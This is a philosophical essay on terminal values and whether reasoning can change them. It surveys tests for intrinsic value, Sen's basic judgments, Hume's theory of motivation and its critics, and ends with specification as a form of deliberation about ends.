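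Another method is to ask whether one would still want the thing if it led to nothing further. Aristotle relied on this when he said that people would choose honour and pleasure even if nothing resulted from them. The method works well for separating a friend from a useful colleague. But it removes only a thing's effects, so it would wrongly count a patient's good test result as terminal when she values it as a sign of health. It can also wrongly reject a terminal value that depends on a condition, like Korsgaard's mink coat.

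Asking whether someone would accept a substitute that did the same job is often a better test. The patient would be just as happy with any other proof that she was healthy, but the owner of the coat would refuse the parka.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked people who think they want only pleasant experiences to imagine a machine that could replace their real lives. It would give them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Nozick thought most people would decline, which suggests that they value actually doing things as well as seeming to do them. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay in the machine.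 When he told them they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent did. Some of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine therefore probably comes from attachment to the life one already has. Answers about imaginary substitutes are evidence of what people value, but they vary with how the question describes the alternative.

Moore proposed a more drastic test in *Principia Ethica* (1903). To find out whether a thing is good in itself, we imagine it existing alone and ask whether its existence would be good. Sidgwick had thought it irrational to aim at beauty that nobody could ever contemplate, and Moore disagreed. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and he thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Nine years later, in *Ethics*, he was inclined to say that nothing is good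 in itself unless it includes some consciousness, which would exclude the beautiful world nobody sees. His doubt about one of the test's best-known results suggests that the test is unlikely to give anyone certainty.

Some things also can't exist alone. Friendship requires friends, and Lincoln's pen would be an ordinary pen in a world without Lincoln. Someone who values the pen for its history would have to imagine much of that history with it, so the pen would no longer be alone. Moore's test also concerns what is good, so it can miss what a person values, such as the miser's gold.

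### Sen's basic judgments

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, Amartya Sen (1967) called a value judgment basic for a person when "no conceivable revision of factual assumptions can make him revise the judgment", and non-basic otherwise. For example, someone who would never think it justifiable to kill a human being, whatever the facts, has a basic judgment against killing.

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, discusses one of Sen's examples, a person who says that a rise in national income, measured at constant prices, indicates a better economic situation. Sen would ask him whether he would still say so if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. Suppose the figures were these:

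| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the poorer half | 30 | 20 |
| Income of the richer half | 70 | 100 |
| National income | 100 | 120 |

If he won't call this an improvement, his judgment was non-basic. He might then say, more carefully, that a rise in national income is an improvement as long as the poor don't lose by it. One could then describe a country where everybody earns more but works twice as many hours. If he withdraws the new judgment, it was non-basic too. If he keeps it, one could ask about a country that earned the extra money by selling its forests, and there would always be another case to try after that.

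This produces an asymmetry. The definition makes a claim about every conceivable factual situation:

J is basic for a person ↔ the person would keep J in every factual situation

If there is even one situation in which the person would give up J, then J is non-basic. But we can't show that J is basic by finding situations in which they would keep it, however many we find, because they might give it up in one we haven't tried. Asking the person directly doesn't help much, since nobody has considered every conceivable situation. Sen concluded that "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic".

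Even showing that a judgment is non-basic takes some care, because people can act against a judgment without revising it. Sen points out that someone may call one thing nicer than another but not choose it because it costs too much. Similarly, a pacifist who admits that she would kill one man to save a city may still think that killing him is wrong but that something else matters more. Her admission shows that her judgment was non-basic only if she has stopped believing that killing is wrong in such cases.

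Basic judgments are not quite the same as terminal values. A terminal value can go with a non-basic judgment, as with the friend who turns out to be cruel. A basic judgment can also be derived. A man may think it wrong to torture children only because he thinks it wrong to torture anyone. If no facts could make him give up the general judgment, none could make him give up the one about children.

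It is easier to show that a value is derived than to show that it is terminal. If someone loses all interest in freedom on learning that free countries are no richer than others, that is strong evidence that she valued freedom only for the sake of wealth. But if nobody can find a further reason why someone values freedom, the value may be terminal, or there may be a reason that nobody has found.

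### Means that become ends

Many things that people seem to value for themselves started out as means. Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* is money, which he thought was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" except for what it would buy. But some people come to want to have money more than they want to spend it, and go on wanting it as they lose interest in the things it could buy. Mill thought that power, fame and virtue could also become ends in this way. A child may behave well to win praise and grow into an adult who would behave well without it. Mill welcomed this change for virtue because people who love virtue benefit others, whereas those who love money or power often harm them.

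This was awkward for Mill, because he also held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He replied that money has become part of the miser's happiness and is no longer a means to it. This could suggest that money is still a derived value, valued for its contribution to a whole, like the slow movement of a symphony. One test is to offer the miser an equally happy life without his money. If he would accept, he values money only as a contribution to his happiness. The sort of miser Mill describes would probably be appalled by the offer. In that case, saying that money is part of his happiness seems to add little to saying that he wants it for itself.

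The psychologist Gordon Allport thought such changes were a normal part of growing up. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea, though he no longer needs a sailor's wages. In another, a good workman feels he has to do a job properly even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it. Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced everything adults want to drives they were born with or acquired in infancy.

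David McClelland (1942), in *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon*, suggested that motives like these may simply be slow to die out. A dog that has learned to come for food when a bell rings will keep coming for a while after the food stops. On this view, the banker's longing for the sea might be left over from when he earned his living there, and might eventually fade.

Even if that is right, it doesn't make the longing a derived value today. The banker knows that sailing will not earn him anything he needs, so he can't be longing to sail for the wages. The longing may be fading, as terminal values can.

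Telling a terminal value from a mere habit is harder. Some people check three times that they have locked the door, though they know they have. They don't value checking, and would be glad to lose the urge. If the banker would welcome a pill that stopped him thinking about the sea, his longing is probably more like their urge. If he would feel he had lost something by taking it, he values sailing at least partly for itself, whatever first made him go to sea.

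### Disagreements about ends

Two people can disagree without having different terminal values. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two doctors who give different explanations of an illness disagree in belief. Two friends disagree in attitude if one wants to eat at a restaurant with music and the other wants to eat somewhere quiet, even if they agree about all the facts.

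Moral disputes usually involve disagreement both about the facts and about what to favour. In *The Nature of Ethical Disagreement* (1948), Stevenson considers a union that says wages ought to be higher and a company that says they ought not to be. The two sides may argue about the cost of living or the company's earnings, and these beliefs matter because they affect what each side will support. But the dispute will end when both sides favour the same wage, even if they still disagree about the cost of living. If they agreed about every relevant fact and still favoured different wages, Stevenson thought no reasoning could settle the matter. One side could still win the other over without reasoning, for example with a moving speech.

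A. J. Ayer had reached a similar conclusion in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He observed that people who argue about whether an action was wrong nearly always argue about the facts, such as what the agent intended and what happened as a result. They hope that an opponent who accepts their account of the facts will come to share their attitude. This often works, because most opponents have had a similar moral upbringing. If an opponent accepts all the facts and still disagrees, they stop arguing and say that he has a distorted moral sense. In Ayer's view, this means only that the opponent has different values. He concluded that people can argue about moral questions only if they presuppose some system of values.

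Sen replied that Ayer's account was misleading, because most value judgments are open to factual dispute. Suppose someone thinks the government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output, because that would cause inflation. If an economist disproves that theory, the person may fall back on the judgment that the government should do nothing that causes inflation. That judgment may rest on another factual belief, about whom inflation harms, and the judgment behind it may rest on yet another. Someone whose value judgments were all basic would need no facts to answer any moral question she could answer, and Sen thought such people were rare.

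Ayer could have accepted most of this, since he also thought that moral arguments were mainly about facts. Putnam mentions another logical positivist, Hans Reichenbach, who similarly argued that people can rationally discuss what their basic imperatives entail. The asymmetry is harder for Ayer to accommodate, because he tells people when argument must end, but they can never be sure that they have reached that point.

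The same difficulty arises for Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He wrote that a disagreement about ends is a case of "thy blood or mine", or of "live and let live", depending on how much the difference matters and how strong the opponents are. As an example, he imagined a committee on the ethics of charging interest, made up of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation, and thought it unlikely that they would produce an agreed document. He thought the same committee might well be unanimous about the effects of state control of interest rates, or at least produce a majority report "with Lenin perhaps dissenting".

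Sen asked how Robbins could be so certain that a disagreement about interest must be basic for both parties. Bentham's *Defence of Usury* (1787) gives good reason for doubt, because it argues against legal limits on interest largely by describing their effects, such as preventing some people from borrowing at all and driving others to accept worse terms from lenders willing to break the law. Someone who condemns interest because it ruins the poor has good reason to find out whether it does. Someone else might condemn it whatever its effects, but we would have to ask them whether they do.

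Robbins partly conceded the point, writing that many of the most pressing difficulties of his time arose because people's aims were badly coordinated, not because people disagreed about ultimate ends. For example, the same people wanted low prices as consumers and security as producers. He also pointed out that stable prices and stable exchange rates, which governments can't always have together, are "ends" only in a loose sense, since people want them for the sake of other things. He could have said the same about allowing or forbidding interest.

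Robbins believed he was describing what most modern economists already thought. But Scarantino writes in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that academic journals received his book badly, and that many of its critics doubted whether economists could or should keep values out of their science. Mongin writes in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* that many economists nevertheless take it for granted that people can't discuss value judgments rationally.

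### The Hopi and the birds

There might be good evidence that a disagreement is basic, even if nobody can prove it. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for such evidence among the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona, and reported his fieldwork in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught birds, kept them on a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected to this, though most of Brandt's American readers would have objected strongly.

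Brandt tried hard to find a factual belief that would explain the difference, such as that birds feel no pain or that animals that suffer are rewarded after death, but he found none. If anything, the Hopi seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than most white Americans did. He concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude".

Michele Moody-Adams objected in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that an action gets its meaning partly from its culture. An American who condemns the game and a Hopi who permits it may therefore be judging different things, even though both see a child with a bird on a string. She thought this might make it impossible to show that two cultures disagree fundamentally.

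Nussbaum and Sen argue that very different traditions can exist side by side in one place, so it may be hard to say which of a culture's values are basic. They write about India, which both Western and Indian scholars have tended to describe as essentially mystical, although it also produced great mathematicians and schools of atheist philosophy. An informant who says that nobody objects to the game may likewise be overlooking some neighbours who do.

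John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) defend Brandt's kind of evidence in *How to Argue about Disagreement*. They think careful observation and interviews can tell us a lot about how cultures differ. They also point out that Moody-Adams's objection applies to claims of agreement too. If outsiders can't understand the Hopi well enough to say that the Hopi disagree with them about cruelty, they can't say that the Hopi really agree with them either.

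This seems a fair reply to a general doubt about fieldwork, and a difference of attitude may well be the best explanation of what Brandt found. But he could check only the beliefs that occurred to him, and one he missed might explain the difference. The attitudes may also have been closer than they look. Many of the Americans whom the game would have shocked also hunted or fished for sport, so both groups accepted some animal suffering for amusement. They may have disagreed about how much suffering amusement justifies, or about which animals count.

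Even if the disagreement was basic, the two sides could still discuss it. A basic judgment is one that no new *facts* would change. An American could ask a Hopi father whether he would let his son treat a dog that way, and the father could ask the American about the fish on his line. Either might change his mind after making the comparison, without learning any new fact about birds or fish.

### The label as a shield

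People in a dispute have an incentive to call their values terminal, whether or not they are, because opponents can attack any reason given for a value. Suppose a woman opposes a new road through a valley because it would bring more traffic to her village. An engineer can answer with a forecast that traffic will fall. If she says instead that she values the valley for itself, his forecast is irrelevant, and he may not know what else to say.

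She isn't necessarily lying. If she has said it at public meetings for years, and her friends have said it with her, she will probably come to believe it. It may even become true, because someone who starts by opposing a road and spends ten years walking through the valley with other protesters may well come to love the place for itself, as Mill's miser came to love money.

Calling a value terminal is also convenient for her opponents. If the engineer assumes the villagers simply have different terminal values, he doesn't have to wonder whether they have noticed something he hasn't. The LessWrong author once dismissed authoritarians in much the same way. When both sides prefer to think there is nothing to discuss, neither is likely to check whether the values really are terminal.

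A person's claim that a value is terminal is therefore weaker evidence when made during an argument. Asking what would change their mind is more useful, and psychologists have found that many people can think of exceptions even to values they call absolute. The woman might admit that she would accept the road if the village had no other way to get people to hospital. She could still value the valley for itself, but she and the engineer could then find out together how long the ambulance takes now. Putnam similarly concludes from Sen's paper that in any important disagreement about values, we assume "at our peril" that the facts are irrelevant.

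## The Humean argument that reason cannot reach terminal values

Suppose the engineer and the woman who opposes his road came to agree about every relevant fact, and she still valued the valley for itself. On a view that goes back to Hume, the engineer would then have nothing left to reason with. Reasoning can show that a belief is false, but her love of the valley isn't the kind of thing that can be false. With its steps written out, the argument is this:

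1. Terminal values are desires.
2. Desires don't represent the world, so they can't be true or false.
3. Reasoning changes beliefs.
4. New beliefs change only desires that derive from other desires.
5. So reasoning can't change terminal values.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that nobody can refute a desire as one refutes a belief. But an argument might change a desire indirectly, by changing a belief, as the news of the earthquake removed the wish to drive to the supermarket. Premise 4 limits this indirect influence to derived desires. Calling a value an axiom does not establish this premise, and most of the dispute is about whether there is good reason to accept it.

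### Hume's version

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts only to learn what sum will pay his debts. Reasoning about causes and effects shows people how to get what they want and avoid what they fear. People who were indifferent to both a cause and its effect would not care how the two were connected.

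Hume inferred that reason can't restrain a passion, his word for desires as well as emotions, because only a contrary impulse could do so and reason has none of its own. He thought that people who believe their reason has overcome a passion are mistaking a calm passion for reason. A calm passion, such as kindness to children, can direct much of a person's life while producing little emotion. Reasoning also produces little emotion, so people easily confuse the two.

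Hume also argued that a passion can't conflict with the truth. A belief is true if it agrees with what it represents, but a passion, he claimed, represents nothing. A man's anger doesn't refer to another object any more than his being "more than five foot high" does. Hume wrote that he could "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason.

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that reason can influence conduct in only two ways. It can inform people that a proper object of one of their passions exists, or it can show them how to get what they want. A man might see a fruit in the distance, wrongly imagine it is delicious, and then choose a bad way of reaching it. Reason can correct both mistakes, and Hume denied that there was a third kind to correct.

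Informing people that something exists can do more than premise 4 might suggest. A woman who learns that the brother she thought dead is living in Lisbon will long to see him, though nobody has shown her a means to anything. A Humean can say that the longing derives from her existing love for him. That seems right, but then "derive" has to cover more than means and ends. Even this broader sense doesn't cover conditional terminal values, so the conclusion has to exclude them.

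### The desire-out, desire-in principle

Hume's comparison of anger with height is hard to accept, because people are angry about things, and someone who wants rain in June wants something definite. Wallace (2006), in *Cómo argumentar sobre la razón práctica*, the Spanish edition of a 1990 English article, suggests that Hume can accept this and need only deny that a desire aims to match how the world already is.

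Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Someone who believes she went shopping on Wednesday should give up the belief if she finds that she didn't, but someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday doesn't give up the intention just because she hasn't gone yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* compares beliefs to sketches of a finished building and intentions to an architect's blueprints. If the building doesn't match the sketch, the sketch is wrong, but if it doesn't match the blueprint, the builders still have work to do.

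The philosopher Michael Smith used direction of fit to argue that nobody acts without a desire. To act is to pursue a goal, and a person with a goal is in a state that the world is supposed to fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so having a goal can't consist only of having beliefs. Wallace accepts this argument but denies that it supports the Humean conclusion. It shows that a desire must be present when someone acts, but not how the desire arose. If reasoning could produce a desire from beliefs alone, the person would still be acting on a desire, but the Humean would be wrong.

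Wallace therefore thinks that Humeans must also defend what he calls the "desire-out, desire-in" principle, that any process of thought that produces a desire began from another desire. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, defends a version of it, that reasoning can change a desire only if there is a desire among its premises. He claims this only of human beings and thinks that creatures with other kinds of minds are possible. He thinks we should accept the principle because it explains human thought and action better than its rivals do. In his view it doesn't follow from what desires or reasons are, and evidence about how people think could count against it.

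Taken literally, this principle is weaker than premise 4. It requires a desire among the premises but doesn't require the new desire to serve the old one. Suppose a man who wants to be fair concludes that his contempt for foreigners is unfair, and the contempt disappears. The principle allows this because his premises included a desire, but the reasoning has removed an attitude that he never held for the sake of fairness. To exclude such cases, a Humean has to add that the wish to be fair can only give the man a wish to be rid of his contempt, and that the contempt itself can fade only by some other process. Contempt often does fade this way, but the claim that it always does needs separate evidence.

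### Are terminal values desires?

If the woman's terminal value is her belief that the valley is worth preserving for its own sake, then it can be true or false, and premise 2 doesn't apply to it. The blog post *Moral Motivation* argues that evaluative beliefs can guide action in a way other beliefs can't. Believing that the airport train is about to leave isn't enough to work out whether to get on it, because you may want to reach the airport or to avoid it, but you can work it out if you also believe that it would be good to go to the airport.

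A Humean can reply that reasoning tells you what to do without making you want to do it. As Hume put it, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." A recruit, for example, can believe in obedience and still bristle at orders. But if valuing includes evaluative beliefs as well as desires, this reply concedes that reasoning may change the beliefs. The Humean argument would then show only that reasoning cannot change the desires.

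Premise 1 also needs an account of desire on which desires resemble values. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in a radio's being on. The man is disposed to turn radios on, but it would be strange to say that he values having them on. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) treats a desire as closer to a feeling. Roughly, a person desires something if fully imagining it would please her. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap still desires his children's happiness, because thinking about it would please him. The man with the radios need not desire anything in this sense.

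Fehige's account suits premise 1 better, but it makes people's desires harder for them to know. On this account, whether someone desires a thing depends on how she would feel if she grasped it vividly and correctly, and few people have done that for everything they say they want. Someone may therefore discover by thinking that she never desired a thing she has pursued for years. Fehige says that how far we should accept that reason can't assess our ends depends on how much we build into the notion of an end.

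Acting from duty seems to be another difficulty for premise 1. May (2013) argues in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* that the Humean theory rules out some of the ways people ordinarily explain what they do. Sinhababu discusses a teacher who turns down a party to mark papers he has promised to return to his students the next day. The teacher says that he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Sinhababu replies that "want" here covers only what people look forward to. Desires also include aversions, and the teacher is averse to breaking his promise. That would explain why the thought of facing his students empty-handed makes him anxious, and why he would be relieved, rather than delighted, if they let him off.

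The anxiety shows that the teacher has an aversion, but not whether he had it before he judged that he ought to keep his promise. The judgment may have produced it. Sinhababu thinks the Humean explanation is better because it is simpler. Everyone has to accept that aversions motivate people, since nothing else explains so well why a man surrounded by bees moves away. The Humean's opponents also have to accept that beliefs can motivate people on their own. Simplicity is a reasonable consideration, but a clear case in which the belief came first would outweigh it.

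### Can a desire be mistaken without being false?

Someone who accepts that desires are neither true nor false may still think they can be wrong in some other way. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* describes a middle position on which all motivation involves desire, but desires can themselves be assessed rationally.

In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a reason for a state of mind is evidence that it is correct. Only some states of mind can be correct or incorrect. It is correct to trust people who are trustworthy and to admire what is admirable, but nothing could make it correct or incorrect to feel dizzy. On this proposal, evidence that someone keeps her word is a reason to trust her, and evidence that something is desirable is a reason to desire it, even if that desire serves no further desire.

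Smith finds the proposal plausible and contrasts it with Hume's view. A desire for a means includes a belief that the means will work, and on Hume's view the only reasons for the desire are the reasons for that belief. A desire for something as an end includes no such belief, so on his view there can be no reasons for it. Derek Parfit thought this was obviously wrong, because everyone always has a reason to want to avoid agony.

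If "desirable" means what people would desire under certain conditions, the standard comes from desires after all. If it means worth desiring, a Humean can ask why evidence that something is worth desiring should change what anyone wants. Evidence that a woman is honest makes people trust her because trusting her is largely a matter of expecting her to be honest, and expectations are beliefs. It isn't clear that wanting something is also a matter of expecting anything. Thomson's proposal may therefore explain how a desire can be incorrect without showing that people can be reasoned out of it.

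### Nagel's motivated desires

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) directly attacks premise 4. As Wallace explains, Nagel agrees that anyone who pursues a goal has a desire for it, but he distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which simply come over people, from motivated desires, which people arrive at by deliberating. For example, a hungry man who finds nothing to eat at home may come to want to go shopping, and that desire is motivated.

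Hume can explain the wish to go shopping, since it derives from hunger. But Nagel argued that a motivated desire need not derive from any other desire. Suppose a woman learns that she will have toothache next month unless she sees a dentist. Nagel would say that her future pain gives her a reason to act now, and that she wants to see the dentist because she recognises this reason. We can say that she wants to avoid future pain, but this desire comes from accepting the reason and doesn't explain why she accepts it. Nagel thought that other people's pain could give her a reason in the same way.

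Wallace describes two forms this reasoning might take. The woman might start from a general principle that reason itself supports, such as that it is good to relieve pain. Nagel thought that someone who rejected such a principle would be treating other people as less real than himself. Or she might reason directly from "this would relieve someone's pain" to "this would be good to do", without a principle as a premise. Both forms assume that rational people's desires follow their beliefs about what is good. Wallace finds this assumption plausible, because people do try to want what they think good and accept criticism when they fail. He thinks Lewis's result in decision theory doesn't refute it, because a demand of reason can hold even though people often don't meet it.

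Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) has a more detailed example, which Sinhababu discusses. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and knows only vaguely that people elsewhere are poor. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from lung disease and low pay and whose employers use violence to keep out unions. She is shocked and dismayed, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall denies that we have to explain her decision by a desire she had before the film. If she had already wanted to relieve suffering, he argues, she would have been inclined to think about how to do it.

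Sinhababu replies that her dismay is evidence of an earlier desire, because people feel dismay when they learn that something they didn't want to happen is happening. The earlier desire was more likely an aversion to people's suffering than a wish to go about relieving it, since that wish would have made the film a welcome opportunity. She could have had this aversion without thinking about it. Sinhababu points out that he strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, but most days he doesn't think about it because he believes she is safe.

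He also imagines Pinkerton, a man with a sadistic streak who despises workers who stand up for themselves. Pinkerton sees the same film, pictures the workers' lives just as vividly, and looks for a summer job helping the employers break the union. If the film can move two people in opposite directions, they must have differed before they saw it, and a difference in desires is the obvious candidate. Sinhababu admits that his opponents could say Roberta and Pinkerton differed in some other motivating state, so the example is evidence only against the view that imagination alone is enough to move people.

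This kind of reply risks making the principle trivially true. If any readiness to respond to an argument counts as a desire, then everyone whom an argument moves already had a suitable desire. Sinhababu tries to avoid this by listing what else desires do. They direct attention, and they cause pleasure or displeasure when people imagine what they desire or learn that it has become more or less likely. We can therefore ask whether Roberta used to wince when a friend was hurt. Nearly everyone does, so he is probably right about her.

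The LessWrong author's new respect for order would be a harder case. A Humean would look for an older wish that order could serve, such as a wish for groups to get things done, and running a meetup might well have shown the author how much order that takes. But this would explain only an interest in order as a means. If an argument led the author to care about order for itself, the older wish doesn't explain the whole change.

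### Korsgaard on what reason requires

Christine Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) questions whether Humeans can argue from reason's supposed inability to motivate. She distinguishes doubt about what reason requires from doubt about whether reason can motivate anyone. Humeans often present the second as an independent argument that reason can't require us to have any particular ends, because it can't move us. Korsgaard replies that reasons have to motivate people only in so far as they are rational, and what counts as rational depends on what reason requires. If reason requires people to care about their own futures, then a woman who sees a dentist to prevent pain next month has been moved by reason. Someone who denies this must already think that reason requires no such thing.

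People's failure to respond to reasons also doesn't settle whether reasoning can change terminal values. Hume remarks that an abstruse argument may silence an opponent without convincing him, and that its conclusions seem to vanish when we leave the study. He is talking about beliefs, which reasoning can still change.

Hume's account may also assume more about reason than he admits. He says that people stop wanting a means once they discover that it won't work. Wallace, following Nagel and Korsgaard, thinks this assumes that it is rational to adjust one's desires to one's beliefs, at least about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that "take the necessary means to your ends" is a demand on people whether or not they want to comply. If reason requires this, it is unclear why it could not require other things.

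A Humean can answer by giving up the demand that people take the means to their ends. On Sinhababu's account, a desire together with a belief about means tends to motivate people, much as hunger tends to make them look for food. This describes how people are motivated, not how they ought to be. A Humean who accepts it can no longer call someone irrational for wanting an end and refusing to take the means to it, which many Humeans want to do, but premise 4 depends only on the description.

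Wallace also thinks Korsgaard moves too fast. Her opponents claim that principles of reason explain how people come to want what rational people would want, not only what that is. The point about direction of fit seemed to show that no such explanation was possible, but Wallace thinks Humeans can't show this without the desire-out, desire-in principle. So Korsgaard is probably right that nobody can settle the question just by saying that reason is inert, but she hasn't shown that people acquire new ends by reasoning.

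### How far Williams lets deliberation go

Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981) is perhaps the best-known modern essay in Hume's tradition, but it leaves more room for ends to change than the numbered argument does. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve something in her "subjective motivational set". Besides desires in the ordinary sense, this set includes her loyalties, projects, emotional reactions, and dispositions to judge things good or bad.

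Williams later described the condition as a "sound deliberative route" from the person's existing motivations to the action, meaning that she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating well from those motivations. The word "sound" excludes reasoning that relies on false beliefs. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks that a bottle of petrol contains gin. He could easily reason his way to drinking from the bottle, but he has no reason to, because that reasoning depends on his false belief about what the bottle contains.

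Williams thought that finding means is only one part of deliberating. People also work out how to fit several aims into one life, decide which of two aims matters more to them, and settle what would satisfy a vague aim, such as having an entertaining evening. He thought that imagination could also create new desires and remove old ones. A man who has always wanted to live alone on an island may stop wanting it when he pictures a February evening there in detail, while another who had never considered it may picture the same evening and want it for the first time. Williams deliberately left the boundaries of deliberation vague.

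If the first man wanted the island for its own sake, deliberation has removed a terminal value. A strict Humean would say that picturing the evening only aroused his other desires, such as his desire for company. Hume believed that vivid images strengthen existing desires, and Sinhababu retells one of his examples. Themistocles had a secret plan to make Athens supreme at sea by burning the ships of the other Greeks. The Athenians told him to explain it to Aristides alone. Aristides reported that the plan was very advantageous and very unjust, and the Athenians rejected it unanimously. Hume thought this didn't prove that they loved justice intensely, because "advantage" was too general an idea to excite them, and they might have voted differently if they could have pictured the burning ships.

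This explanation fits the Athenians well, since they surely wanted power already. It is less convincing for the man who had never thought of living on an island, because the only evidence that he already had a hidden desire for solitude may be that he now wants to live there. If Williams is right about such cases, premise 4 is false unless we refuse to count imagining as reasoning.

Williams discussed Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought the family's claim is false if no sound deliberation could lead Owen from his existing motivations to joining. Williams's opponents hold that Owen could have such a reason anyway, and that by reflecting on it he could acquire a motivation that did not depend on his earlier ones. According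 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ask why judgments about reasons should be able to change people's beliefs but not their intentions.

Williams's view is mainly about which reasons people have, so it doesn't by itself show what argument can do to them. *Normativity and the Will*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Wallace's essays, agrees with Wallace that the general requirement that moral demands be able to motivate people has Humean consequences only if one also assumes the disputed principle that all motivation begins in desires that reason doesn't guide.

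### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) uses an imaginary case to test whether a terminal value could ever be irrational. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day, though when Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday pain will be worse, that he will be the one to suffer it, and that the names of the days are only a convention.

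Parfit concluded that the man's pattern of concern is irrational. If he is right, Hume was wrong to say that a preference can't be unreasonable unless it rests on a mistaken judgment. Hume had accepted something close to this case, writing that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater".

Sharon Street argued the opposite in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In her view, if such a person's attitudes really are coherent, he is strange but not mistaken, because what someone has reason to care about depends ultimately on what he already values. She thought people find this hard to believe mainly because they haven't imagined such a person in enough detail.

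Suppose that on Monday the man has an appointment for a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. He would pay £1 to exchange it for an agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, when he minds that day's pain, he would pay £50 to change back. If the hospital agrees both times, he ends up with his original appointment and is £51 poorer. A Humean can call this foolish if the man would rather keep his money. But a man who held this attitude coherently would foresee this and make Monday's change irreversible. He would know that he was going to regret the change on Tuesday, but that wouldn't deter him, because on Monday he doesn't care how he will feel on Tuesday.

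He then has no other desire that an argument could use to change his mind. If a friend tells him on Monday how much the operation will hurt, and that Tuesday is just a name, he agrees with both points. Parfit would say that he is failing to respond to a reason, and Street would say that he has no such reason. Most people side with Parfit at first, probably in part because they suspect that nobody could be like this without being confused. The example requires us to set that suspicion aside, which is difficult.

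Whether the man is irrational is also a different question from whether argument could change him. If Parfit is right, the man could still be unmoved by any argument. He might also change even if Street is right, because he might come to find it absurd to care so much about what a day is called. On Street's view, though, that absurdity would count against his indifference only if something in his own values made it count.

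Milder versions of his attitude are common. Many twenty-year-olds care very little about the pain they will suffer at seventy. Some begin to care when they think hard about it happening to *them*, seemingly without learning anything new. Nagel would say that they have recognised a reason, and Sinhababu would say that a vivid image has strengthened a desire they already had. Both explanations fit these cases, which therefore give little support to either side.

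### A limit on reasoning

If the Humean argument succeeds, it shows that people can't gain or lose an unconditional terminal value by reasoning alone. Such values could still change in other ways, because desires have many causes besides reasoning. Hunger and lust come and go every day, and Hume thought that custom could build up a strong but calm passion over time. The banker's longing for the sea may fade, and a student may come to care about medicine by practising it.

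An argument could even be among the causes of a change in terminal values. A man might read a book defending monarchy, like its author, start going to meetings with other admirers of the book, and after a year find that he no longer minds being told what to do. He would not have changed without the book's argument. But if the company changed him, and would have done so however bad the book's reasoning was, his change is consistent with the Humean argument.

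## Reasoning about ends by specification and coherence

The reasoning in the book about monarchy could have changed what its reader wanted for its own sake only if it did more than show him how to get what he already wanted. Philosophers have described two kinds of reasoning that might do this. Specification makes a vague end more definite. In reasoning from coherence, a person checks how well their values and judgments fit together and adjusts the ones that don't.

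### Making an end definite

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. The title of Aurel Kolnai's paper *Deliberation Is of Ends* contradicts him, but Aristotle's remark may be less restrictive than it sounds. He wrote that we deliberate about what is "toward the end", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two meanings of this phrase. Something can be "toward" an end by causing it, as a cloak keeps someone warm, or by being part of it, as good conversation is part of a good dinner party. Looking for the parts of an end means working out what the end is, and on Wiggins's reading Aristotle thought this was partly an intellectual problem.

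Some ends are too vague for anyone to start looking for means to them. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and read the newspaper until the seat arrived, without changes or stops. A commuter might say this is a great idea and someone should build it. Millgram replies "build what?", since nobody can ask a supplier to bid for a part until someone has decided what the thing is.

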